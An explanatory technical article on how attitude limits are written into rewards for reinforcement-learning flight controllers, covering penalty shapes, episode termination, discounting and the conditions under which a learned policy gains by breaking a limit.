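# Penalties, task rewards and attitude limits in learned flight controllers

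## What is a safe attitude, and how does a controller learn to fly?

A flight controller is the software that reads an aircraft's sensors many times a second and sets its motors and control surfaces in response. Most small drones use a fixed formula for this. Researchers also train controllers by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries commands, usually in a simulator, and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The designer defines the score, which is the only measure of good flying used in training. If the score depends only on how quickly the aircraft finishes a turn, training will produce fast turns regardless of how far the aircraft tilts. A designer who also wants the aircraft to stay roughly upright has to include that in the score or enforce it elsewhere, and this requirement will often conflict with the aircraft's task.

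### Roll, pitch, yaw and tilt

Attitude is the orientation of a vehicle relative to the ground. Engineers usually describe it with three angles. Roll is rotation about the line from nose to tail, which lowers one wing and raises the other. Pilots call the resulting angle "bank". Pitch is rotation about the line from wingtip to wingtip, which raises or lowers the nose. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, which changes the heading, the compass direction the nose points in.

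Often a single angle is enough. Tilt is the angle between the vehicle's own vertical axis and true vertical, so that 0° is upright, 90° is on its side and 180° is inverted. Yaw does not affect it. Roll and pitch combine according to

cos(tilt) = cos(roll) × cos(pitch).

An attitude limit is a bound on roll, pitch or tilt that the vehicle must not cross, and each time step spent past it counts as a violation. The choice of angle matters because a drone with 50° of roll and 50° of pitch is within a 60° limit on either one, but its tilt is about 66°, which would violate a 60° limit on tilt.

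### Why a steep attitude costs height

In level flight a wing's lift points straight up and balances the weight. Banking tilts the lift sideways, which turns the aircraft but leaves less lift to carry the weight. *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a pilot-training aid written by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, with Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers, explains that the path then curves downward unless the wing produces more lift. To hold height at a bank angle φ, the wing has to produce 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight. It gets the extra lift by meeting the air at a steeper angle, but beyond a critical angle the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops sharply, which is called a stall. The *Airplane Flying Handbook* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the standard example of a level turn at 60° of bank, which doubles the load on the wing and raises the stalling speed by 41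 percent.

The same geometry makes steep banks attractive. In a steady level turn the heading changes at a rate of g tan φ / V, where g is gravitational acceleration and V is airspeed. For a small drone flying at 18 metres per second, and leaving out the time it takes to roll in and out of the turn, the figures are:

| Bank | Lift needed (× weight) | Rise in stalling speed | Turn rate | Time to turn 90° |
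|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.15 | 7% | 18°/s | 5.0 s |
| 45° | 1.41 | 19% | 31°/s | 2.9 s |
| 60° | 2.00 | 41% | 54°/s | 1.7 s |
| 75° | 3.86 | 97% | 117°/s | 0.8 s |

At 75° of bank, an aircraft flying at less than about twice its normal stalling speed cannot hold its height. Past 90° the lift has a downward component, and pulling back on the controls, which raises the nose in ordinary flight, drives the aircraft towards the ground. APS's *Airplane Upset Recovery Training Aid*, a training firm's copy of an older industry manual, therefore has the pilot ease off the lift first and then roll towards the nearest horizon. The US Navy's air training command (CNATRA, 2003) similarly requires students recovering from inverted flight to lose as little height as possible and not to "split-S", that is, pull through the bottom half of a loop.

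According to the FAA, speed and load build up quickly in a spiral dive, and a startled pilot who pulls back hard while rolling level can break the airframe. If the aircraft stalls and enters a spin instead, it loses roughly 1,000 feet in the first turn and about half that in each later one.

A quadrotor runs into the same problem sooner, though it has no wing to stall. Its four rotors all push along the body's vertical axis. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Attitude Control* (Koch, Mancuso and colleagues, 2018) describes how it steers. More thrust on one side makes it roll or pitch, and a difference in torque between rotors spinning in opposite directions makes it yaw. To move sideways it has to lean, and then only thrust × cos(tilt) holds it up. A drone whose motors can deliver at most 20 m/s² of acceleration, against gravity's 9.81, can hold its height up to a tilt of about 61°, but beyond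 that it sinks whatever the controller does.

Returning upright also takes height. Suppose such a drone is motionless and upside down, and can rotate at 5 radians per second. Turning upright takes 0.63 seconds. If the motors idle during the turn, the drone drops 1.9 metres and reaches about 6 m/s, then needs nearly another 1.9 metres to stop at full thrust. A good controller would save some of that height, but not all, by applying thrust before the half-turn was complete.

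### Unsafe for whom?

Aviation has never settled on a single angle that counts as dangerous. The FAA uses the term "upset" for an aircraft that unintentionally exceeds 45° of bank, 25° nose up or 10° nose down, or flies at a speed wrong for the conditions. Airliners usually turn at about 25° of bank, and FlightGlobal's *Flight upsets* notes that an upset in an airliner might not be a problem for a fighter or an aerobatic aircraft. The 2017 training aid dropped the fixed angles. ICAO and the manufacturers consider an aircraft to be in an upset whenever it is diverging from what its pilots intend. A crew can use this definition because they know what they intend, but it is harder to use for a learned controller, whose designer has to specify the intention beforehand, usually as numbers.

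Being upside down is a failure for a delivery drone, but it can be part of the task in aerobatics. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a quadrotor to fly through a series of waypoints, each with a prescribed position and tilt. In their hardest real-world test, the drone flew repeated vertical loops and passed inverted through a gate that was sliding sideways at about 1 metre per second. Its motors had the 20 m/s² ceiling used above and never ran in reverse, so the drone could not hold itself up while inverted and depended on the momentum of the manoeuvre.

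The controller that flew this way received a reward when the drone crosses a waypoint, and a larger one the closer the drone's position and tilt were to the prescribed values. It lost reward for rotating fast, changing commands abruptly or pointing the nose away from the direction of travel, but not for being upside down. In simulation, the drone succeeded on every flight with the waypoint moving at 1.0 m/s and on 78 percent at 3.4 m/s, although the waypoint moved at no more than 2 m/s in training. *ASTER* (2026) went further, using a learned controller to fly a quadrotor through inverted loops with a weight hanging from a cable.

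Which attitudes are safe depends on the hardware as well as the task. An ordinary quadrotor can hover only upright. *AcroRL* (Rodriguez, Sayag and colleagues, 2026) used motors that can reverse their thrust, which let the drone hover inverted too. The team trained one policy to flip the drone over and another to flip it back, and both worked on a real vehicle. Each policy is penalised for the gap between the direction of gravity, as the drone measures it, and a desired direction. Reversing the desired direction turns a penalty on inverted flight into a penalty on upright flight. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used reversible thrust, to get a fallen quadrotor from any attitude on the ground back to a stable hover. A strict tilt limit that applied from the start would rule out such a recovery.

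### Learning to turn east

Suppose a small fixed-wing aircraft is flying north and must turn east without ever rolling beyond 60°. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues trained a controller in simulation to reach given values of roll, pitch and airspeed on one such aircraft, the Skywalker X8, a flying wing with no tail or rudder. Because the aircraft changes heading by rolling, a heading task needs only one more control layer, which sets the target roll.

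At each time step, which lasts 0.01 seconds in the simulator, the controller observes a state consisting of airspeed, roll, pitch, rates of rotation and the distance to each target, along with the same quantities from a few steps earlier. It then outputs an action, here the settings for the throttle and the surfaces that control roll and pitch. The policy, in this case a small neural network, is the learned rule that determines the action from the state. The simulator calculates where the aircraft is 0.01 seconds later and returns a reward, which is a single number, and the cycle repeats.

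The part of the reward that scores the job itself is the task reward. For the turn it could be minus the heading error divided by 180°, which comes to −0.5 while the aircraft still points north and 0 once it points east. The learner does not try to maximise any one of these numbers. It maximises the return, their sum over the flight, in which later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

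Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026) uses a γ of 0.99 for a learned controller that brings an aircraft out of a spin. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a reward one second away keeps only 37 percent of its weight, and one five seconds away keeps less than 1 percent. At 0.999, the reward five seconds away would keep 61 percent. A designer therefore has to choose γ carefully when consequences are slow, such as when an aircraft runs out of height some seconds after a bad turn.

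Training consists of many short flights, called episodes. Bøhn and colleagues ended each episode after at most 20 seconds and started the next from a random state. These states were close to the target at first, but later included up to 150° of roll, which is nearly upside down. Termination means ending an episode as soon as a particular event occurs. Han and colleagues, for example, terminated a flight when the drone left a box around its next waypoint. A designer may also terminate an episode when the aircraft crosses an attitude limit. The effect of this on the learner depends on the rewards it would have collected if the episode had continued.

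A value estimate is a prediction, usually from a second neural network, of the return still to come from a given state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the value estimate, and clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can also learn from stored experience from older versions of the policy, and it adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

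The X8 controller needed about two million steps of training with PPO, or five and a half hours of simulated flight, which took an hour on a desktop computer. In severe simulated turbulence it then reached its targets in 92 percent of tests, compared with 86 percent for a hand-tuned conventional controller. The method can therefore learn to fly, but the reward used here gives the controller no incentive to respect an attitude limit. At each step the reward deducts up to 0.3 for roll error, similar amounts for pitch and airspeed errors, and a little for jerky commands. The roll deduction depends only on the distance from the target roll and stops growing at about 57°, so errors of 60° and 150° receive the same deduction.

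### A preference has a price

A preference for less roll differs in kind from a rule never to roll beyond 60°, because the preference allows a little more roll if the aircraft gains something worthwhile in return. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats roll as a preference. Its reward is the sum of nine tracking terms, in which accurate roll adds at most 0.2 per step and each of the three position coordinates adds at most 0.5. A policy that earned no roll reward would lose 0.2 per step, but would score higher overall if it gained more than that in position. This is reasonable for a task that is mainly about following a path.

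A limit allows no such trade. *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2026) requires the roll angle to stay between a lower and an upper bound, both short of 90°. Two flights might turn east, one peaking at 59° of roll and the other peaking at 61° but arriving slightly sooner. Someone who only prefers less roll will see little difference between them and may well choose the second. Under a 60° limit, the second flight is unacceptable however soon it arrives.

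The heading reward does not account for this. Using the turn rates in the table, and before discounting, a turn at 30° of bank returns about −125, one at 60° about −42 and one at 75° about −19, provided the aircraft has the speed to fly it, so the turn that breaks the limit gets the best return. The learner receives what Koch and colleagues call "a single numerical reward" for each action. To enforce the limit, the designer can subtract from that reward when the roll is too large, end the episode, count violations in a separate budget (a constrained Markov decision process) or let other software override the command. The policy observes its roll angle, but 60° has no special significance unless the designer applies one of these measures there.

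## How is an attitude limit written into a reward?

The usual method is subtraction. At each time step the designer's code computes a penalty term, a number that grows as the attitude worsens or switches on once it is unsafe, and takes a multiple of it off the task reward:

r = task reward − w × penalty

The penalty weight w converts the penalty into units of task reward. In the turn east, every 18° of heading error reduces the reward by 0.1 per step. If the penalty equals 1 at the roll limit and w is 0.1, a step at the limit reduces the reward by the same amount as 18° of heading error.

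*Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) uses a simple attitude penalty for a quadrotor. The reward rises as the drone nears a target point and falls in proportion to its absolute roll, pitch and yaw. It also includes penalties for speed and rotation, and a small constant bonus for staying in the air.

Weights are easier to choose when the task reward has a known maximum. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small aircraft to intercept other drones, and later flew it against real targets. The reward for closing on the target is at most 1 per step. The team gave the penalty on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, a weight above 1 so that a step close to a stall can have a negative total reward even while the aircraft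 closes on its target. The term for keeping the target in the centre of the camera image has a weight below 1 because it is meant to influence the policy only slightly.

### Penalties that grow with the angle

The penalty can take many forms. The table shows five, each with a 60° limit on roll, φ, and a weight of 1.

| Penalty | Formula | 30° | 59° | 61° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
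| Quadratic | (φ/60°)² | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 2.25 | 9.00 |
| Squared excess | ((φ − 54°)/54°)² above 54°, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 5.44 |
| Capped ramp | (1 − e^(−3x))/(1 − e^(−3)), where x goes from 0 at 54° to 1 at 60° and stays there | 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −ln(m + 0.000001), where the margin m is 1 − φ/60°, or 0 past the limit | 0.69 | 4.09 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
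| Fixed charge | 1 above 60°, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quadratic penalty rises smoothly through the 60° limit. Going from 59° to 61° adds 0.07, whereas a 30° bank, well within the limit, already incurs a penalty of 0.25. The term therefore acts as a preference for level flight and reduces the reward for every turn. Its advantage is that the slope gets steeper with the angle, so a steeply banked aircraft can always reduce its penalty by rolling back slightly.

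A penalty with a threshold is zero in ordinary flight. In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024) penalized the squared excess over a threshold in a simulated F-16, where a learned controller corrects the pilot's pitch commands. The penalty on angle of attack starts at 90 percent of the limit, to keep the aircraft from getting close. But a squared penalty grows slowly at first. At the limit it is only about 0.012 before weighting, so the weight has to be large for the last few degrees to matter. A linear penalty avoids this slow start. The robot simulator Isaac Lab includes one for joint angles (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*), which is zero inside the limit and rises at a constant rate outside it.

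Van Hamersveld and colleagues apply the capped ramp to angle of attack. The ramp rises quickly, reaching 82 percent of its full value halfway between the warning angle and the limit, and then stays at 1 however far past the limit the aircraft goes. Caps are common in other reward terms too. For joint speeds, Isaac Lab caps the counted excess at 1 radian per second, "to avoid huge penalties" according to a comment in the code. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) clip the tracking errors of a simulated business jet, and with their scaling the deduction for roll error stops growing at 30°. A cap keeps one bad moment from outweighing the rest of the training data, but an aircraft already past the cap gets no immediate reward for coming partway back.

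A logarithmic barrier becomes very steep just inside the limit. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, use one to keep the control surfaces and throttle away from their end stops. In theory the penalty is infinite at the limit, but the team adds a millionth to the margin, which caps the weighted penalty at about 0.7 per control. In simulation, the learned controller rarely had a control at its stop for more than 0.02 percent of the time, while a conventional controller reached about 2 percent on the rudder. The team attributes much of this to the barrier because earlier versions of their controller showed more saturation. The same formula would work for roll, but it would also penalize a 30° bank.

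### Charges for crossing the limit

A fixed penalty for each violation is the most literal translation of the rule. Before discounting, the total penalty for a flight is w times the number of violations. However, this gives the learner little information about how to recover, because an aircraft that rolls back from 100° to 80° still receives the same penalty. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* tests stepped rewards for tracking, which differ from a fixed penalty but also stay constant over ranges of error. An error inside a tight band earned 1, one inside a looser band earned 0.3, and anything else earned nothing. Most policies performed worse than with smooth rewards, although one type of network was hardly affected.

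Some designers combine a threshold with a graded penalty. In *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025), the drone receives a positive reward if it is near its target and the sum of its squared roll and pitch is within a set band. Otherwise it receives a penalty proportional to its roll and pitch, so it can always reduce the penalty by levelling out.

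A designer can also apply a single penalty and end the flight. In *Swooper*, Huang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor to grab objects as it flew past. If it tilts too far or leaves a set box, it receives a penalty of 10 and the episode ends. The total reward lost by crossing the limit is more or less than 10, depending on what the quadrotor would have earned had the flight continued. The documentation of mjlab, a robot-learning library, distinguishes episodes that end in failure from those that run out of time. The learning algorithm counts rewards beyond the end as zero after a failure, but still estimates them when time runs out.

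Ending an episode when the aircraft exceeds an attitude limit removes all later rewards, which lowers the return if those rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative. Suppose the limit is 60° of roll, the discount factor is 0.99, and an aircraft turning from north to east reaches 60° after half a second, while still pointing north. Holding 59° and finishing the turn gives a return of about −36. Exceeding 60° and taking a one-off penalty of 10 gives about −26, so the policy that fails at once gets the better return. A penalty of 30 would make finishing the turn the better option.

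The flight reward in Huang and colleagues' first stage of training has the same weakness in principle. All its terms are zero or negative, and a drone hovering a metre from its target loses as much in ten steps as it would by failing. Training still worked, and after a second stage with positive rewards for grasping, the drone picked up its object in 21 of 25 real flights. A policy that reaches the target quickly loses little, so the risk is greatest early in training, before the policy can do the task.

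The terminating angle depends on the task. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) trained one simulated quadrotor policy for inspection and another for faster, more acrobatic flight. The inspection policy's episodes end when roll or pitch exceeds 15°. The acrobatic policy's limit is 180° on the shortest angle between the actual and target orientations, but that angle can never exceed 180°, so the limit has no effect. For a quadrotor carrying a load on a cable, *RoVerFly* (2025) sets the limit at 90° on each of roll, pitch and yaw.

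A bonus for every step survived makes early termination a loss. In the turn east, adding 0.5 to every reward would make them all zero or positive, so ending early would never raise the total. But two flights of equal length collect the same bonus, so it cannot favour a 59° bank over a 61° one unless crossing 60° ends the flight. Lagos Suarez and colleagues give the acrobatic policy 0.05 per step and the inspection policy 0.01, on the view that a larger bonus encourages the learner to try riskier actions. They changed several other settings at the same time, so their results cannot isolate the bonus's effect.

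These forms often appear together. Catak and colleagues give a reward of 0.1 for each step survived and subtract the square of any excess over a limit. They also end the episode with a penalty of 400 if two of three protected quantities (angle of attack, load and pitch rate) stay past their limits for two seconds, or 600 if any of them exceeds its limit by half. With their discount factor of 0.99, the survival bonus is worth at most 10 in future reward, so the terminating penalties are much larger. But if a single quantity is 40 percent past its limit, neither terminating penalty applies, and the only penalty is the squared excess. In two simulated tests with steady pitch commands, both the learned controller and a conventional one kept the aircraft within its limits.

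### Multiplying instead of subtracting

When a reward is a sum of terms, a good score on one term can make up for a bad score on another. Marquis and colleagues use the same kind of nine-term sum as the path-following reward described earlier, and an aircraft with 60° of roll error can still receive 2.2 of the 2.4 points available per step.

Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TACO*, multiply the terms instead. Each factor is built from expressions of the form

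1/(1 + λx²)

where x is an error and λ sets how fast the factor falls. For hovering, the reward is a position factor times an attitude factor. Take λ = 10 for the attitude factor, with the angle in radians. A drone in exactly the right place then earns 1 if it is upright, 0.08 at 60° of tilt and 0.01 upside down. An average of the same two factors would still pay it 0.5 when inverted. If no factor can exceed 1, the total can never be higher than the worst factor, so accurate positioning cannot buy back a bad attitude.

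Multiplying the reward by an attitude factor still does not impose a limit, because the factor hardly changes between 59° and 61°. Multiplication also weakens the other signals. While the attitude factor is 0.01, moving to the right place raises the reward by at most 0.01, so there is little incentive to improve position until the learner has learned to stay upright.

When a reward formula mixes sums and products, it matters which terms are added and which are multiplied. The hovering reward in *AirGym* (2025), a training platform for drones, multiplies a position reward by the sum of four others, including one for staying level. A drone far from its target therefore earns little for being upright, and one that is close but badly tilted can still earn the other three. A designer worried about inversion would instead want the position reward to depend on attitude.

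### Which angle enters the penalty

Yin and colleagues use a different angle for each task. For hovering, it is the full rotation between the drone and an upright target. For flips, it is the deviation of the flip axis. Rolling around that axis does not change the angle, so this factor does not penalise the flip itself. For flying in a circle, it is the angle between the drone's nose and the direction to the centre of the circle. A drone that faces the centre has to pitch its nose down to stay on the circle, so this factor penalises the tilt that the manoeuvre needs. The real drone nevertheless circled at more than 70° of tilt and performed 14 flips in a row.

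A careless choice of angles penalises harmless states. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* gives roll, pitch and yaw the same weight. If zero yaw is north, its reward penalises facing east as much as lying on one side, which would be a poor rule for an aircraft whose task is to turn east. *RoVerFly* also includes yaw in its 90° condition, so the episode ends if the drone turns to face backwards, even if it is level. As described earlier, separate bounds on roll and pitch allow a larger total tilt, so a drone limited to 15° on each can tilt by up to 21°.

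A subtler problem affects a penalty that is standard in robot learning. Isaac Lab measures how far a robot is from level by taking the direction of gravity as seen from the body and adding the squares of its two horizontal components. When the robot is level, gravity points straight down through the body and both are zero. In terms of roll φ and pitch θ, the three components of a unit gravity vector are

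−sin θ, sin φ cos θ and cos φ cos θ,

apart from differences of sign between conventions. The third equals cos(tilt). Since the three squares add up to 1, the penalty is 1 − cos²(tilt), or sin²(tilt). The alternative 1 − cos(tilt) uses the third component directly.

| Tilt | sin²(tilt) | 1 − cos(tilt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 180° | 0 | 2 |

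The sin² penalty is zero for an upside-down vehicle, because gravity again lies along its vertical axis and squaring removes the change of direction. Past 90° the penalty falls as the vehicle tips further, which pushes the policy towards full inversion. A vehicle that starts at 120° and rotates at a constant rate accumulates about a quarter as much penalty by continuing to 180° as by returning upright. The cosine penalty rises all the way to 180°, so it always pushes the policy towards upright, though only weakly near 180°, where it is nearly flat.

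The sin² penalty falls as the tilt increases past 90°, but this fault stays hidden if training episodes end before the robot tilts that far. The code that ends an episode for bad orientation, in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, compares the tilt itself with a limit, so a tilt of 180° exceeds it. An example in the mjlab documentation sets that limit at 1 radian, about 57°, so a robot trained with it never reaches the angles where the penalty falls. If a designer removes the termination, perhaps so that a drone can learn to recover from a fall, the penalty starts to favour staying upside down.

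When a drone rolls steadily past inverted, its measured roll goes from 179° to −179°, a jump of 358° for a movement of 2°. This doesn't affect a penalty on the absolute value of the roll, but it can distort a penalty on the distance from a target roll. If the target is 170° and the drone is at −179°, simple subtraction gives an error of 349° instead of 11°. The jump also appears in the policy's input. Roll and yaw become impossible to tell apart when the nose points straight up or down, which is why Lagos Suarez and colleagues describe orientation with quaternions, sets of four numbers that avoid this problem. Yin and colleagues use a rotation matrix, and for flips they count the roll cumulatively, so that two full turns make 720°.

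When a manoeuvre includes inverted flight, the designer can measure the error from a target that changes during the manoeuvre. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated jets to fly loops and barrel rolls by comparing roll, yaw, flight path and speed with a recorded or constructed manoeuvre at every step. The penalty for an error e is e/(1 + e), which levels off for large errors, and a large enough deviation can end the episode. This reward therefore penalises a jet for being upright at the top of a loop.

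### A re-entry study that dropped its penalties

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, tried many of these forms on one problem and describe what they kept. Their simulated spacecraft enters the atmosphere at a height of 93 km and a speed of 7,378 metres per second, and slows to about 150 metres per second by 10 km, when a parachute can open. It steers with two flaps and a set of thrusters. The controller has to follow commanded values of angle of attack and bank, which is measured relative to the direction of flight, and keep sideslip, the sideways angle between the nose and the direction of flight, at zero. An episode ends if the angle of attack leaves the range from 0° to 60°, the bank exceeds 90° either way, or the sideslip exceeds 20°.

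The team's basic measure of error is quadratic:

c = (angle-of-attack error/2°)² + (sideslip error/10°)² + (bank error/10°)²

With −c as the reward, every imperfect step gives a negative reward, so the controller can lose less by flying into a failure state to end the episode. The team tried adding an extra penalty for unsafe deviations, and also tried ending the episode outside the safe range with a penalty of 1,000 or 8,000. A bonus for each step survived made the flights much longer, though sometimes less accurate. Replacing that bonus with a reward for reaching a low altitude by the end gave no improvement.

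In the end all of these gave way to a single term that is always positive:

attitude reward = max(0.001, e^(−2c))

The team subtracts from this a penalty for firing the thrusters and moving the flaps. Surviving a step always earns some attitude reward, and accurate flight earns more, so this one term replaces both the error penalty and the survival bonus. Episodes still end when the vehicle leaves the safe ranges, but without a penalty.

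With the other errors at zero, an angle-of-attack error of 1° earns 0.61 and an error of 2° earns 0.14. Beyond about 3.7°, this part of the reward stays at its floor of 0.001. At the discount factor of 0.99, perfect flight earns up to 100 in future reward, and a vehicle that leaves the safe range loses whatever it could still have earned. A vehicle stuck at the floor loses at most 0.1. Termination therefore gives a strong incentive to stay in the safe range when the vehicle can still recover, but almost none when it cannot. The reward as a whole can also be negative, because full thrust subtracts 1 per step.

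Fabisch and colleagues call these trials "non-systematic, preliminary experiments" and give no scores for the rewards they discarded. The trials are evidence that a controller can learn this task without an explicit penalty for unsafe states, but not that penalties of 1,000 or 8,000 fail in general.

The team tested the weights on control effort more systematically, although it ran training only once per setting. Flap weights between 0.03 and 0.2 gave good controllers with little flap movement. Learning to fly the whole trajectory usually took 250,000 to 600,000 training steps, but it took about a million at a weight of 0.2 and 2.2 million at 0.5. Raising the thruster weight to about 1 reduced both thruster use and attitude errors. Above that, the controller still could not complete the trajectory after 2.5 million steps. These weights penalize effort rather than attitude, but the results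 show that a heavier penalty can delay learning even when the finished controller is good, and can prevent it altogether.

With the final reward, the best of four learning algorithms outperformed a conventional controller under standard conditions. It performed poorly from starting attitudes absent from its training, so the team retrained with varied attitudes, masses, mass distributions and flap responses. In tests on 100 new variations, the conventional controller completed the trajectory in 79 percent of cases. Three purely learned controllers completed it in 98, 99 and 100 percent, and three that added learned corrections to the conventional commands in 93 or 94 percent. The purely learned controllers had a larger median error in angle of attack, 0.10° to 0.12° against 0.05°, but far fewer large errors. They also used the thrusters and flaps more.

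Under the same reward, results depended greatly on the algorithm. The best algorithm normally uses three steps of actual reward in each update of its value estimates. Cutting this to one reduced the total reward per flight from 10,492 to 3,184, though this was tested in only one training run. A reward that fails with one algorithm may therefore work with another.

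## When does breaking the limit pay?

Even if training finds the policy with the highest possible return, that policy will break the attitude limit if doing so gains more task reward than the penalty takes away. A designer can often work out in advance whether the gain will exceed the penalty.

### Three seconds inverted

An aircraft has to reverse course. A level turn takes 12 seconds. A split-S, in which the aircraft rolls inverted and pulls through, takes 8 seconds, 3 of them inverted. If the reward deducts 1 for each second of delay and w for each second inverted, and there is no discounting, the returns are

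level turn: −12

split-S: −8 − 3w

The split-S gets a higher total reward whenever w is below 4/3. In general, to deter a violation, the penalty weight has to exceed the task reward gained by the violation divided by the time spent in violation. A study of driving rewards, covered later, uses similar calculations.

Now suppose the designer doubles the delay penalty to get quicker flights. The level turn then returns −24 and the split-S returns −16 − 3w, so the threshold rises to 8/3. A weight of 2, which was enough before, is now too small, even though the attitude penalty has not changed.

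The threshold also depends on the manoeuvre. A split-S with the same total time but only 1 second inverted would need a weight above 4. The designer therefore has to find the highest ratio of gain to violation time among all the manoeuvres the aircraft can fly, including ones that nobody has thought of.

This can go wrong in the turn east. The table uses the same simplified turn as before, with 0.01-second steps and a fixed penalty for each step spent past 60° of roll.

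| Bank | Steps past 60° | Return, no charge | Return, charge 0.1 | Return, charge 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0 | −42 | −42 | −42 |
| 61° | 160 | −40 | −56 | −104 |
| 75° | 77 | −19 | −27 | −50 |

A penalty of 0.1 per step is ten times what is needed to deter a 61° bank, but 75° remains the best choice because the steeper turn finishes sooner and incurs the penalty on fewer steps. Making 75° worse than 60° requires about 0.29 per step. A penalty proportional to the excess can deter both steeper banks while penalizing the 61° bank less, and 0.02 per degree per step is just enough to make 60° the best of the three.

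### A small chance of a large penalty

Often a risky manoeuvre only might end badly. Say it is worth G if it succeeds and −P if it fails, and that a safe alternative is always worth A. With a probability of failure p, the risky manoeuvre has the higher expected return when

(1 − p)G − pP > A, or p < (G − A)/(G + P).

With G = 10, A = 8 and P = 100, the threshold is 2/110, or 1.8 percent. The penalty is fifty times the possible gain, yet the best policy still breaks the limit if doing so fails one time in a hundred. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 percent requires a penalty of 1,990, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

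A very large penalty can make staying on the ground the best policy, because even careful flight carries some risk. Suppose the careful manoeuvre fails 0.1 percent of the time and the fast one 1 percent, with the same rewards for success as before, and staying on the ground earns 0. The careful manoeuvre is then the best choice for any penalty between about 212 and 7,992. The fast manoeuvre is best below that range, and not flying is best above it.

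The range of penalties that makes careful flight the best policy can also vanish. If the careful manoeuvre fails 0.5 percent of the time and the fast one 0.6 percent, the fast one is best up to a penalty of about 1,657, and staying on the ground is best beyond that. Careful flight is never best because it gives up a fifth of the reward to lower the failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Penalties that arrive late

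Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards. At 50 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash penalty of 100 counts for 37 if the crash comes 2 seconds after the aircraft starts the manoeuvre, and for less than 1 if it comes 10 seconds after.

The discount factor applies at each step, so its effect over time depends on the control rate. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a racing drone with a factor of 0.997 at 90 steps a second, which leaves 76 percent of a reward's weight after one second and 7 percent after ten. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), also on drone racing, uses 0.999.

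Many violations become unavoidable some time before they happen. An aircraft that starts a split-S too low is still flying normally, but it can no longer avoid the ground. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable and calculate how large a penalty must be to keep the best policy out of it. They assume that the outcome of each action is certain, that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within H steps. After the violation, the vehicle loses C on every step from then on.

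At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which gives a return of

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

At worst, a safe action earns r_min for ever, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between −1 and 0, this reduces to C > 1/γ^H. At 50 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed 2.7 per step if the ground is 2 seconds away, and 152 if it is 10 seconds away. If the episode ends at the violation, a single penalty can replace the endless series, but it must be 100 times as large, or about 273 in the first case and 15,200 in the second.

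These figures are on the high side because the calculation compares the best unsafe flight with the worst safe one. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves more generally that a finite penalty is enough, and that its size depends on the longest time to failure, the reward function and the discount factor. The penalty has to be larger if the vehicle can keep collecting reward after the violation, as an aircraft can after exceeding a roll limit of 60°.

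Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated running robots, where a violation usually meant a fall. It achieved competitive rewards with fewer violations than several other methods. They assumed that falls could be foreseen 10 steps ahead, so at their discount factor of 0.99 the delay raised the first term of the formula by only 11 percent. The method also used a learned model to predict those 10 steps, so the penalty alone does not explain the results. Both the penalty and the prediction are harder to get right for an aircraft that runs out of height several seconds after its mistake.

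### When crashing is the cheapest option

As the turn east showed, ending an episode early can pay when every step loses reward. Discounting puts a ceiling on that loss. If every step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, flying on for ever costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If a crash ends the episode with a penalty below 100, crashing at once is better than flying on without finishing the task. A policy that can finish in 100 steps loses only 63, so a penalty of 70 would make finishing better than crashing. But early in training the policy cannot finish, so it loses 70 if it crashes at once and 100 if it flies on.

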